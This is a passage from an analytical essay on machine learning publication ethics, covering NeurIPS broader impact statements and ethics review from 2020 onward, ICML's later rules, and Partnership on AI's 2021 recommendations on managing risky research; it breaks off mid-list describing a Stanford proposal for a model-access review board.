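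The 90% figure is probably too high as a measure of serious effort. More than 1,500 statements counted as attempts because they passed the 60-word threshold, whatever their content, so a 70-word explanation of why a paper could have no effect on society would have qualified. The 74 shorter statements that Ashurst and colleagues found ambiguous matter less, because the opt-out rate would be between 7% and 11% however they were classified.

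The figure also covers only accepted papers. Several thousand rejected papers included statements too, and those may have been better or worse.

Authors can comply with a norm, and even put effort into it, without accepting it. In 2020, NeurIPS authors had to include the section whatever they expected of one another. The best sign of acceptance is that 75% of theory papers went beyond the single sentence that would have been enough. Perhaps their authors thought the exercise worthwhile, or felt that colleagues would think badly of them for skipping it. But reviewers had to mark the section as adequate or not, so writing a paragraph was also an easy way to guard against an unsympathetic reviewer.

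In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist question, which provided a better test of how authors had received the requirement. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them (32.9%). In 2020, every accepted paper had included the section, and 90% had something in it.

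Their software could have missed discussions that used other words, so they read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a detected statement and found no missed discussions. With 95% confidence, such a small sample rules out only the possibility that the software missed statements in more than about 22% of the 1,566. Even at that rate, the true share of papers with a statement would be about 48%, still far below 90%.

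Most authors, then, seem to have written statements in 2020 because they had to. The comparison with 2021 is imperfect, because the 2021 instructions concentrated on negative effects and the discussion now took up space in the paper, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. Some authors who accepted the principle may have decided they had nothing bad to report. Still, Hecht and colleagues had written in 2018 that papers almost never considered negative effects, so voluntary discussion in a third of papers would be a considerable change, even with a checklist to prompt it. Such discussion was closer to a habit among some researchers than a norm that bound the whole field.

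### Burden, expertise and speculation

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the objections, although its writers wanted the requirement to succeed. Five of the six had helped write a guide for NeurIPS authors to writing the statements. The paper draws on experience with ethics boards and grant applications to list many ways the rule could fail.

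They expected busy researchers to neglect the section. A team with a few hours left before the deadline will work on its experiments, because those affect whether the paper is accepted. Two hours for each of 9,000 submissions comes to 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work. That is a real burden on the field, although two hours is tiny beside the time an individual author needs to write the paper. Prunkl and colleagues reply that good guidance would reduce the burden, and that it would fall as researchers gained experience. Authors wanted such guidance, and 92% of respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said that examples of statements would have been most useful.

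Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Prunkl and colleagues think asking a computer scientist to foresee effects on society may be as inappropriate as asking an ethicist whether a computer could calculate something efficiently. They cite an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health, social and ethical risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews some said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

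Defenders answer that researchers know things the specialists do not. The inventor of a method is well placed to say what others could build with it and when it fails, and a social scientist may need that information before starting. This is a good reason to ask authors about technical limits and likely applications, but a weaker one for asking them to work out alone how those applications will affect employment or democracy. Few authors sought the kind of help that had made the difference for the nanoscientists. In the 2020 survey, only about 16% of submitters (six people) had sought help from anyone other than their co-authors.

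Many authors also called the exercise speculative. Hecht and colleagues had answered this objection two years earlier. They argued that researchers already speculate when they justify a paper or grant proposal by the good it will do, so under the rule they would only have to be equally thorough about the harm. They also thought many harms were easy to predict. For example, people had seen for years that driverless vehicles could put drivers out of work.

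The first part of this reply works against an author who promises social benefits and then declines to discuss harms, but not against a theorist who proves a theorem and promises no benefits. The second part applies mainly to harms that people already discuss. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) identifies "failures of imagination" as a key obstacle to anticipating risks, and a rule that starts with harms already in the newspapers does little to overcome those failures.

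### Whether a single paper is the right unit

Even an expert with plenty of time might have nothing useful to write about one paper's impact, because machine learning advances in small steps. If 200 papers together halve the error rate of face recognition, and each makes the same proportional improvement, then each reduces the remaining errors by about 0.35%. All 200 teams could truthfully write that their own work made almost no difference to surveillance, although together they had made it much more effective. Shevlane objects to examining papers one at a time for the same reason.

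Prunkl and colleagues add that the rule may mislead individual researchers into thinking they are the best judges of their own work's ethics, when reducing harm takes many people outside the laboratory. Authors also write the statement only after they have finished the research, whereas a university ethics board or a funder can ask for changes before it begins.

One answer from defenders of the requirement draws on Hecht and colleagues, who wanted authors to name the laws or further inventions that would make their work beneficial overall. For instance, the inventor of a system for distributing small online jobs might support extending minimum wage laws to the people who do them. Authors can propose such remedies without knowing how much one paper contributes to the problem.

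Prunkl and colleagues suggest that the statements could be more useful together than individually, because hundreds of them might show policymakers which risks researchers agree on and where they disagree. The dataset from Ashurst and colleagues made this kind of analysis possible, and it showed some agreement. Authors in all regions and types of institution wrote about privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. But these were already established research topics, and counting the risks authors mention can reveal a neglected one only if at least some of them have noticed it.

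The objection is convincing against using impact statements to decide which papers to publish, because it would make no sense to reject the two-hundredth paper on face recognition for harm that the first 199 had mostly done. It is less convincing against asking authors to think about the consequences of their work. A researcher who recognises that a whole line of work is leading to harm can choose a different next project, as Redmon did without a conference rule requiring him to consider the question.

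### Why a safe statement was the sensible choice

Authors also had practical reasons to avoid saying much. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and then whether the submission raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were not supposed to let the second answer affect their score, but a paper they flagged could go to additional reviewers with expertise in ethics, and the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

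An author who knows of a serious way to misuse a new method may help readers by describing it candidly, but this cannot improve the paper's chances, because reviewers score the science. It might also alert a reviewer who would not have thought of the misuse. If candour carried a hypothetical 2% risk of rejection for a paper that would otherwise be accepted, an author who cares only about acceptance would write something bland, and would do the same at 0.1%, because candour offers that author no offsetting benefit. Only an author who values honesty for its own sake, or who expects colleagues to disapprove of evasion, has a reason to take the risk.

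Authors who thought reviewers ignored the statements did not have this fear, but they also had no reason to put effort into them. A brief, inoffensive paragraph suited both groups.

The original proposal would have made candour even riskier. Hecht and colleagues wanted a researcher who repeatedly chose harmful projects to have trouble getting a job or promotion, as a plagiarist would. If hiring committees did that, authors who frankly described the harms of their work would be providing evidence against themselves.

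Prunkl and colleagues point out that a company may also want its researchers to play down risks, either to protect its business or to avoid legal liability. About 38% of the accepted papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry. Academics have careers to protect too, and emphasising only benefits was already standard practice in papers.

Liu and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen statements from 2021, which suggest what authors consider safe to write. In 14%, authors warned about malicious users, often in connection with fake videos, fake news or surveillance. In 18%, they warned about using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong conditions. In both kinds of warning, authors attribute the harm to somebody else. They proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 11% of statements, and had carried one out in five of the 231 papers.

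One of these papers presented a method that learns by imitating an expert, and cautioned that, like any other imitation learning method, it could produce harmful results if the expert's own behaviour was flawed. The warning is true, but it is so general that no reviewer could hold it against this paper in particular.

Fear is only one possible explanation for bland statements. Many authors may have had nothing alarming to disclose, or may not have thought long enough to find anything, and their statements would look the same. The GPT-3 paper contained the longest and one of the most detailed discussions of harm at the 2020 conference, and it still won a best paper award. But it came from a famous laboratory with staff who studied misuse, and a PhD student with a first submission could not count on similar treatment.

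Hecht and colleagues had predicted that some authors would reuse stock paragraphs, and argued that even these would be better than no statement. Prunkl and colleagues are less sure, because a reassuring paragraph can make readers think that somebody has examined the risks. They suggest prizes for good statements, encouragement to cite them, and a larger role for the section in peer review. A larger role in review would give authors a reason to work harder on the section, but it would also make candour riskier unless reviewers credited authors who admitted a serious risk and marked down those who had overlooked one.

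## How conferences enforced and then softened the requirement

In 2020, NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely for a poor broader impact statement, but it could reject one after an ethics review. The results of those reviews show when and how severely the field's institutions were willing to penalise colleagues' work.

### From a flag to a decision

Ethics review began in response to complaints about the 2019 conference. One accepted paper described a program that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher condemned it on Twitter as transphobic. Another described a way to predict whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. An organiser of the 2020 conference told Shevlane that the previous year's committee had passed the problem on as "something that really needs to be dealt with".

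Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe how the system worked in its second year:

1. A technical reviewer or area chair who saw an ethical problem ticked a box on the review form and could name the expertise needed, such as privacy or discrimination.
2. An algorithm assigned two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise to the paper.
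3. The ethics reviewers wrote their assessments, and the authors, technical reviewers and area chair could reply to them.
4. The area chair considered these assessments together with the technical reviews. Most papers went no further.
5. If the problem was serious, the program chairs and the ethics review chairs decided whether to accept the paper, accept it on condition of changes, or reject it.

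In 2020 the organisers recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed a flagged paper only if it had strong technical reviews. They did not define what counted as harm, because they hoped that precedents would accumulate. In 2021 they recruited 105 and had every flagged paper reviewed, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds, so that more authors would receive advice.

### How often the chairs used their power

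The 2020 program chairs published their results in a report that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The table combines those results with the number of submissions from Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) and the 2021 figures from Bengio and colleagues. Percentages are shares of all submissions.

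| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 9,467 | 9,122 |
| Ethics reviewers | 22 | 105 |
| Papers that qualified for ethics review | 13 (0.14%) | 265 (2.9%) |
| Accepted on condition of changes | 7 (0.07%) | 8 (0.09%) |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 (0.04%) | 1 (0.01%) |

Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. But the 2020 chairs reported four rejections "because of ethical considerations".

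The two years are hard to compare directly, because in 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only papers with strong technical reviews. Roughly 43 of the papers flagged in 2021 were good enough technically, counting the 42 or so that NeurIPS accepted (16% of those flagged) and the one it rejected on ethical grounds. The chairs rejected about 2% of these 43 and attached conditions to 19%. In 2020 they had rejected 31% of 13 papers and attached conditions to 54%. The 2020 sample is small, and its papers may have had worse problems, but the chairs do seem to have become more lenient.

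Even the single rejection in 2021 was partly due to timing, because the chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. NeurIPS published all eight conditionally accepted papers after their authors made the necessary changes.

NAACL, a conference on natural language processing, had similar results that year. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that reviewers and area chairs flagged about 150 papers. The program chairs accepted seven on condition of changes and eventually rejected one of those.

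Fortnow could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used for its four rejections in 2020. He thought there could be legitimate reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but warned that reviewers might also reject a paper because they disliked its results or research question. The unexplained rejections were also less useful for building a norm, since other researchers could not learn from them what to avoid. In 2021 NeurIPS published the ethics reviews of accepted papers and those of rejected papers whose authors agreed.

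### The chess paper

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2021), one of the eight conditionally accepted papers, shows what the chairs objected to. It describes a neural network trained to recognise chess players by how they play. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, with the opening moves removed, the network picked the right person out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time. According to a Science news story that Low (2022) reposted, the researchers thought similar systems could in theory identify people by how they drive or by when and where they use their phones.

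An ethics reviewer quoted by Liu and colleagues expected the method to interest marketers and law enforcement and warned of privacy violations. One of the program chairs called identifying chess players "a pretty benign application" but found little discussion of how well the method might work elsewhere. The authors had answered on the paper's checklist that they discussed negative effects, and had pointed to a passage on privacy in their conclusion. The chairs accepted the paper on condition that the authors expand this discussion, and hoped the revision would be "a strong signal" that matched the seriousness of the problem.

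The authors added an ethics section to the revised paper. They explained that their method could link a player's anonymous account to a known one, and that players could make this harder by choosing different openings on each account. They also argued that researchers should measure such risks in a fairly harmless setting before anyone builds similar tools for more sensitive ones. Shevlane points out that the introduction still implied that chess was a test bed for general identification methods. In his view, the authors had invented a new justification after the fact, and changing the paper's language was enough to get it accepted.

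The chairs had objected to a thin discussion of privacy but not to building a system that could identify anonymous people, and they published a full description of how the system worked.

But the authors also changed their release plans. They had written on the checklist that they would release the model files when the paper became public, but they withheld the code from public download because of the model's "sensitive nature" and told readers to contact them for access. In *AI unmasks anonymous chess players*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, someone who appears to be one of the authors wrote that they had not released the model, code or data and hoped the work would serve as a warning about privacy. The ethics review may have persuaded them, or they may have reacted to publicity or reconsidered on their own. If the review persuaded them, a mild sanction aimed at the paper's wording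 led to restraint that the chairs had not demanded.

### From a compulsory section to a checklist

The chess paper included a checklist because NeurIPS had dropped the compulsory broader impact section that year. Authors now answered questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and the organisers encouraged them to add a short justification. Most of the questions concerned scientific practice, such as whether authors had stated their assumptions. Two dealt with the subject of the old section: whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, and whether they had read the new ethics guidelines and made sure the paper conformed to them.

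NeurIPS still expected authors to discuss negative effects, but the discussion could go anywhere in the paper, and leaving it out was not grounds for rejection.

The organisers presented the new arrangement as a development of the old one, writing that the program chairs had "consolidated the effort started in 2020" (NeurIPS, 2021). They made the change after reviewing the requirement and considering a survey of authors. Authors had complained in 2020 that they did not know what to write, and the new guidelines gave them examples of possible harms, including disinformation, surveillance and the energy used to train large models. Bengio and colleagues described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and said they wanted to prompt reflection rather than police submissions.

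The same events also look like a retreat. Once authors could omit the discussion without penalty, about two-thirds of accepted papers had none. The change also made ethics review harder. Bengio and colleagues found that ethics reviewers could not judge whether authors had thought about the issues from the checklist's pointers to relevant passages alone, so many reviewers had to read the whole paper in a short time. Bengio's group conceded that separate sections on social impact and limitations make ethics review easier.

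Yet ethics review grew as the compulsory statement disappeared. NeurIPS had 22 ethics reviewers in 2020, 128 in 2022 and 396 in 2023. The organisers had stopped requiring a little reflection from everyone and were giving more attention to a small number of papers. They had also backed away from penalties, but they still thought a conference should examine ethical problems.

Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) likewise wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that ethics reviews "were not designed to be punitive or exclusionary", and that the conference should establish norms to guide and educate authors rather than penalise them for important technical work. In the separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, reviewers flagged 81 papers and the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31. The ethics chairs still recommended rejection or conditional acceptance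 for four of these, leaving the decision to the track's chairs.

Luccioni and colleagues also reported that people had asked during the 2022 review whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. NeurIPS had rejected four papers on such grounds two years earlier, but some participants still did not know that this could happen.

### Whether reviewers recognised the same problems

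Conferences can enforce a norm through peer review only if reviewers roughly agree on what breaks it. In 2021, 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one of their reviewers, and only eight papers at the conference had flags from more than one.

NeurIPS also ran an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. This avoided the problem that a reviewer might not bother to flag a paper somebody else had already flagged. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, with only three papers in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

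The specialists agreed more often, but not consistently. Percentages reported by Bengio and colleagues imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%.

Some technical reviewers had misused the flag, for example on papers they thought presented their results badly. Others had failed to flag papers that the organisers thought obviously needed review. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for subjects such as surveillance and face generation, and for datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Shevlane objects that such a search finds papers that mention surveillance, while much other work in computer vision also makes surveillance more effective. The search would miss a paper that describes a general method without using the word.

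Researchers still seemed to recognise ethical problems inconsistently in 2022, despite their added experience. Technical reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers, but the ethics chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. More than 112 flags came without an explanation. NeurIPS then required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when flagging a paper.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of submissions flagged across both tracks fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which the ethics review chairs interpreted as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The figures support this better for the dataset track, where the rate fell from 25% to 11%, than for the main track, where it fell from 3.5% to 3.2%. The new form may explain the main-track drop. Excluding the 80 papers that reviewers flagged in 2022 without naming any area, the main-track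 rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. Changes in how reviewers flag papers can also affect the rate in either track. The chairs did not report how many papers they rejected on ethical grounds that year.

### Why rejection stayed rare

Shevlane gives several reasons why conferences rarely used rejection, their strongest sanction. Rejection is all or nothing, whereas papers vary in how much harm they might do, and the field has no agreed way to measure that harm. Any strict standard would also exclude too many papers. He argues that if NeurIPS rejected half its submissions on ethical grounds, researchers would be extremely upset and the conference would become a different institution.

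A strict standard might also exclude the best papers. An AI safety researcher agreed with Shevlane that, roughly speaking, the most dangerous papers are often the best, because they add the most to what AI systems can do. The GPT-3 paper won an award at the 2020 conference, although OpenAI itself worried about misuse of the model. A conference that rejected such papers would lose the prestige that makes its rejections matter.

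Physicists once tried a less drastic sanction. In 1939 Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He and several colleagues arranged for the journal *Physical Review* to record when it received papers on nuclear fission but to publish them later. Authors could then delay revealing a discovery and still prove that they had made it first. The scheme failed because a French team published the main result in *Nature*. NeurIPS offered nothing similar, and a delay would have achieved little because preprints were already online.

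Shevlane argues that because the chairs could reject almost nothing, ethics review drifted towards problems that authors could fix, such as how they had conducted the research. For a paper that used brain recordings from monkeys to improve computer vision, ethics reviewers asked how the researchers had treated the animals and who had approved the experiment. Another team published anonymous brain recordings from consenting participants doing mental tasks. The ethics review still concentrated on data protection, rather than on what employers or governments might do with headbands that measure mental effort.

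Ethics review also led to changes in wording. A paper on steering text generators originally said that AI could help fight misleading content. An ethics reviewer replied that reducing the risks was "an extremely complex socio-technical problem" and called the failure to acknowledge this a key ethical weakness. The authors copied the reviewer's phrase into the paper, which NeurIPS accepted.

Pressure on wording can also make a paper less candid. One paper submitted to ICLR 2022 stated that its work was relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that such AI might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and recommended discussing the implications of this particular paper. The authors deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

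Researchers also have little influence over how others apply their work. They do not know who reads a paper, and they cannot withdraw a method from someone who misuses it. They can add a warning, but developers are not obliged to follow it or even read it. NeurIPS, for example, accepted a paper on reconstructing medical scans with AI after telling its authors to warn against using the method on patients without further study.

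### What ethics reviewers recommended

Shevlane took notes on 14 papers and their reviews, so his examples might not be typical. Liu and colleagues used a larger sample, reading all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS had made public in 2021, which covered 50 papers. They sorted the reviews by the problems reviewers raised and the changes they recommended. The sample includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected ones, whose reviews stayed private.

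| What the ethics reviewer did | Reviews | Share of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a matter of policy, such as missing ethics approval or a missing impact statement | 21 | 22% |
| Raised another ethical issue, such as bias, surveillance or a questionable dataset | 67 | 70% |
| Recommended identifying or discussing a problem | 49 | 51% |
| Recommended steps to reduce harm | 26 | 27% |
| Recommended adding material to the paper | 64 | 67% |
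| Recommended removing material | 6 | 6% |

These figures support Shevlane's claim about wording much better than his claim about research conduct. Reviewers recommended additions about ten times as often as removals. Many additions were further discussion, though some were useful documentation or tests of how well a system worked for different groups of people. But most reviews raised issues beyond approvals and paperwork, and many of these concerned effects on society. Technical reviewers had similar interests. In 2021 they flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications and impact, more than for any other area.

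In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer said that the paper shared its problem with its whole subfield, and some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. One paper had used JFT-300M, Google's private image collection, and the reviewer wrote that responsibility for such an established dataset "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". This is fair to the authors, but if every reviewer reasons this way, no author will ever face consequences for following a harmful common practice. Another paper had used a dataset of tiny images, since withdrawn by its creators. The paper's authors admitted that they had chosen it only because an earlier conference paper had used it, and they agreed to replace it.

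Authors were generally cooperative. They said they were willing to adopt some or all of the suggestions in 56 of the 96 reviews. Across all flagged papers, including the rejected ones, authors responded to only 31% of ethics reviews, probably because those whose papers were failing on technical grounds had little to gain from discussing ethics. The organisers had extended ethics review to those papers hoping to educate everyone, but most authors seem to have engaged with it when publication was at stake.

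Statements that authors wrote without prompting from an ethics reviewer were weaker. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them from the same year. NeurIPS had directed authors to discuss negative effects, but 36% of the statements mentioned benefits, and 8% dismissed the question because the work was theoretical. Others left the problem to practitioners or future research.

### Other conferences and the rules in 2026

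Variants of these rules spread quickly. By 2022, according to Shevlane, the main natural language processing conferences had some kind of impact statement and ethics review, and ICLR encouraged authors to include an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers. CVPR, the computer vision conference, strongly encouraged authors to discuss ethical and social implications and told reviewers to count thoughtful discussion in a paper's favour. This gives authors a reason to be candid that the original NeurIPS rule did not provide.

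ICML first copied the NeurIPS checklist. Its 2023 guidelines included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative effects, and reviewers were to consider the guidelines in their evaluations. In 2024, ICML made impact statements compulsory, three years after NeurIPS had dropped the same requirement.

The requirement is easy to satisfy. ICML's 2026 call for papers offers a ready-made statement for work whose ethical and social implications are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Authors who use it say that their work aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

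NeurIPS had offered a similar sentence in 2020, but for theoretical papers, whose authors could say that they foresaw no consequences. Authors who use ICML's version concede that there are consequences and decline to discuss them. ICML's condition also covers far more papers, because the consequences of almost any improvement in machine learning could be called well established. An author worried about upsetting reviewers can paste the text in within seconds, though ICML gives a reason to hesitate by warning that ethics reviewers will see the statement if somebody flags the paper.

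ICML also relaxed its ethical guidelines in 2025. The 2024 version of its *Publication Ethics* required authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations "whenever there are risks" associated with their methods or applications. The 2025 version limited this to risks "directly associated" with the work, and encouraged authors to propose mitigations where feasible instead of expecting them to. It added that authors need not comprehensively address speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. Papers on subjects such as weapons were previously supposed to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks, but the 2025 version says authors "may also suggest" them.

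This limit addresses the old complaint that authors cannot predict what others will do with a general method. But it applies to much of machine learning, including many of the methods with the widest effects. In the same revision, ICML made authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies, and listed the practices the Act bans, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. ICML's 2026 text, *Research Ethics*, keeps both the looser guidance on distant social effects and the more specific guidance on legal duties.

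Ethics reviewers at ICML cannot reject a paper. The program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality, but only "in extreme cases". NeurIPS also still relies on specialist reviewers. In May 2026 it called for volunteers to review up to five papers each, during either two weeks in July or an emergency period that ran into August (NeurIPS, 2026).

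## Industry guidance on publication, and what companies did

Conference organisers could judge only the papers submitted to them, and a company can put a model online or keep it to itself without submitting a paper. From 2019, several organisations therefore tried to persuade companies and research groups to adopt their own common practices.

### From a dinner to a white paper

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited members of the AI community to dinner. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report that the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. The company had made an advance with possible malicious uses, such as a program that generated video or one that found security flaws in software. The panel had to decide whether to publish the paper,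 code, training data and trained model.

The guests foresaw several problems that appeared later in the year. If one company withheld a result, another laboratory might soon publish something similar, so a review might delay publication by only a few months or years. The delay would help only if somebody used it to prepare defences. Many guests also thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than to withhold the finished work.

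Afterwards, 20 researchers answered a short survey. One group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted openness at all, it should standardise the rules instead of letting each organisation invent its own.

Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific and do not give the size of each group. The agreement on standard rules is still interesting, because people who would restrain themselves only if others did the same would want such rules. But the guests did not agree to adopt any rules, only that any rules should be standard. Crootof cited the dinner in Lawfare that autumn as a sign that OpenAI was already influencing others. OpenAI was one of the hosts, so the dinner is better evidence of its own efforts than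 of others' response to them.

The Partnership then held workshops for two years. It ran two in May 2020 with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, which then sent in its own requests. The institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) called for every conference and journal to require impact statements, and for researchers to publish their expected results, including social effects, before starting a project. It also asked for stricter peer review of riskier papers, a network of peers to assess models, and tools such as expert panels to help decide what to publish. Finally, it asked for extra pages in which authors could report negative results.

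The institute called the field fragmented and its publication norms "contradictory in many cases". It wanted a standardised approach across many countries. Because the workshops had drawn on people interested in AI ethics, these requests reflect the hopes of reformers and are weak evidence of what the typical NeurIPS author thought.

### The six recommendations

The Partnership on AI published its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, on 6 May 2021, with contributions from more than 30 people. The paper makes two recommendations to each of three groups.

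| Group | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more in papers | The size of the advance, the reason for the work, its possible consequences and the computing power used |
| Individual researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal | Seminars, and conversations with colleagues in other disciplines |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Asking about possible harm when a team is still forming its ideas |
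| Research leaders | Commend researchers who identify harm | Support for people who draw attention to risks in their own or colleagues' work |
| Conferences and journals | Include consequences in peer review | Judging how well authors discuss them |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review of risk | Experts from several fields, who might suggest cutting details or releasing work in stages |

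Several of these proposals respond to complaints about the 2020 NeurIPS requirement. Authors had objected that one small paper has no measurable effect on society, so the Partnership on AI suggested that they discuss societal effects in proportion to their contribution. Researchers who made a minor improvement in face recognition could cite an existing discussion of surveillance and add a sentence or two, while those who made a breakthrough would need to write much more. To protect candid authors, the Partnership also warned conferences against judging a paper's danger only by the harms its authors had listed.

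The Partnership acknowledged that authors can reduce their obligations under the proportional rule by playing down their contribution. In 2019 researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating an advance. The rule would instead give a laboratory with a dangerous new method a reason to present it as routine.

The Partnership also listed factors that might place research at a higher level of risk:

- It makes some activity possible on a vastly larger scale.
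- It involves vulnerable communities or legally protected characteristics, such as race.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious area.
- It departs radically from common model designs or changes how the field works.
- It allows the impersonation of people or of human abilities.
- Its applications could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or weaken institutions.

The Partnership called its list of risk factors incomplete and said that research with these factors was not inherently wrong but needed more scrutiny. It suggested the factors for a future system of risk levels, like biologists' biosafety levels, but set no thresholds. GPT-2 would have met at least two of the factors, since it could imitate a human writer and produce text in bulk, and so would nearly every later chatbot. The list would therefore give a reviewer reason to look harder at most language models, but no basis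 for deciding which ones to withhold.

The dinner guests and the Montreal institute had both wanted common rules. The Partnership decided that AI research appears in too many kinds of venue for it to recommend one editorial policy, and it admitted that the field had reached no consensus. Some people at its meetings thought consequences were outside a researcher's job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Even those who agreed on the goal often disagreed strongly about how to balance openness against possible harm. Stem cell journals had followed an international scientific society when they wrote their ethical guidelines, but AI journals and conferences had no comparable agreement on risk to follow.

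### Who adopted the white paper

The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* cited the white paper in a 2021 editorial announcing that the journal would ask for an ethical statement in papers on identifying individuals and related sensitive data, according to Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*. In its *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2021), Partnership on AI told the US government that the editorial had endorsed its recommendations.

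The endorsement was not independent, because one of the nine people the white paper thanks for significant contributions, Liesbeth Venema, worked at *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal's rule was also narrower than the Partnership's advice that all papers should consider consequences. An open letter that many researchers signed in 2020 may also have prompted the rule. The letter was to Springer, which belongs to the journal's publisher, and concerned a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. This gave the publisher its own reason to look carefully at research on identifying people. Because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, a change at one journal affected few of them.

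NeurIPS had similar rules, but it did not get them from the white paper. It announced its checklist in March 2021, about six weeks before the Partnership published, and the Partnership praised the checklist as a step in the right direction. The editors of the journal TMLR say they adapted its *Ethics Guidelines* from those of NeurIPS. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) advised organisers on many of the same problems, but it was responding to a 2022 report from the US National Academies. Counting every later ethics rule as a success for the Partnership would therefore greatly overestimate its influence.

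The Partnership continued to work with conference organisers, holding a workshop in February 2022 with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Many conferences had not yet begun any ethics review. Deborah Raji, who had helped run ethics review at NeurIPS, told the participants that different rules at different conferences made it harder to hold anyone accountable. The hosts' *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022) offered "a menu of options", including prizes for ethical work and training for reviewers, rather than a common rule, and invited any organiser who tried one of the options to get in touch.

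Srikumar and colleagues, a group that included three Partnership staff, wrote that December of "low uptake". They suggested that conferences might start by making ethical reflection voluntary, which would give authors less reason to game the process. They also mentioned that some companies had introduced ethics reviews, but did not attribute these to the white paper. *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the only adopter named in either their paper or the statement to the US government, although the Partnership had good reason to publicise any laboratory that had followed its advice.

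The companies were mostly silent. People from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft had contributed to the white paper or commented on drafts, but the Partnership said that they did not speak for their employers. Rosie Campbell, who led the writing, was working at OpenAI by the end of 2022, so she may have brought the ideas there. A company could also have adopted some of the advice without announcing it, since few publish the details of their internal reviews. This might have made the company more careful, but it would have done little to establish a norm, because researchers elsewhere cannot come to expect a practice they do not know about.

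### Stanford's proposal for a review board

A year after the white paper, four Stanford researchers wrote in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) that the field still lacked norms for releasing foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-3 that people can adapt to many tasks. They pointed out that the main developers followed very different policies in May 2022.

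| Developer | Release policy in May 2022 |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience | Broadly open release |
| OpenAI | Public access through an interface |
| Microsoft | Access through an interface for selected academic researchers |
| Google and DeepMind | Papers only, for their largest models |

In 2019, Hugging Face and AI21 were the two companies that most clearly deferred to OpenAI, but the restraint they both showed did not lead them to adopt the same policy. By 2022, Hugging Face was leading BigScience, an open project, while AI21 was about to publish joint principles with OpenAI.

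Liang and colleagues did not expect developers to agree on one. They proposed a board that would judge individual requests for access:

1. A developer announces that a model is available for research.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal that explains the project, the access it needs and how the team will manage any risks.
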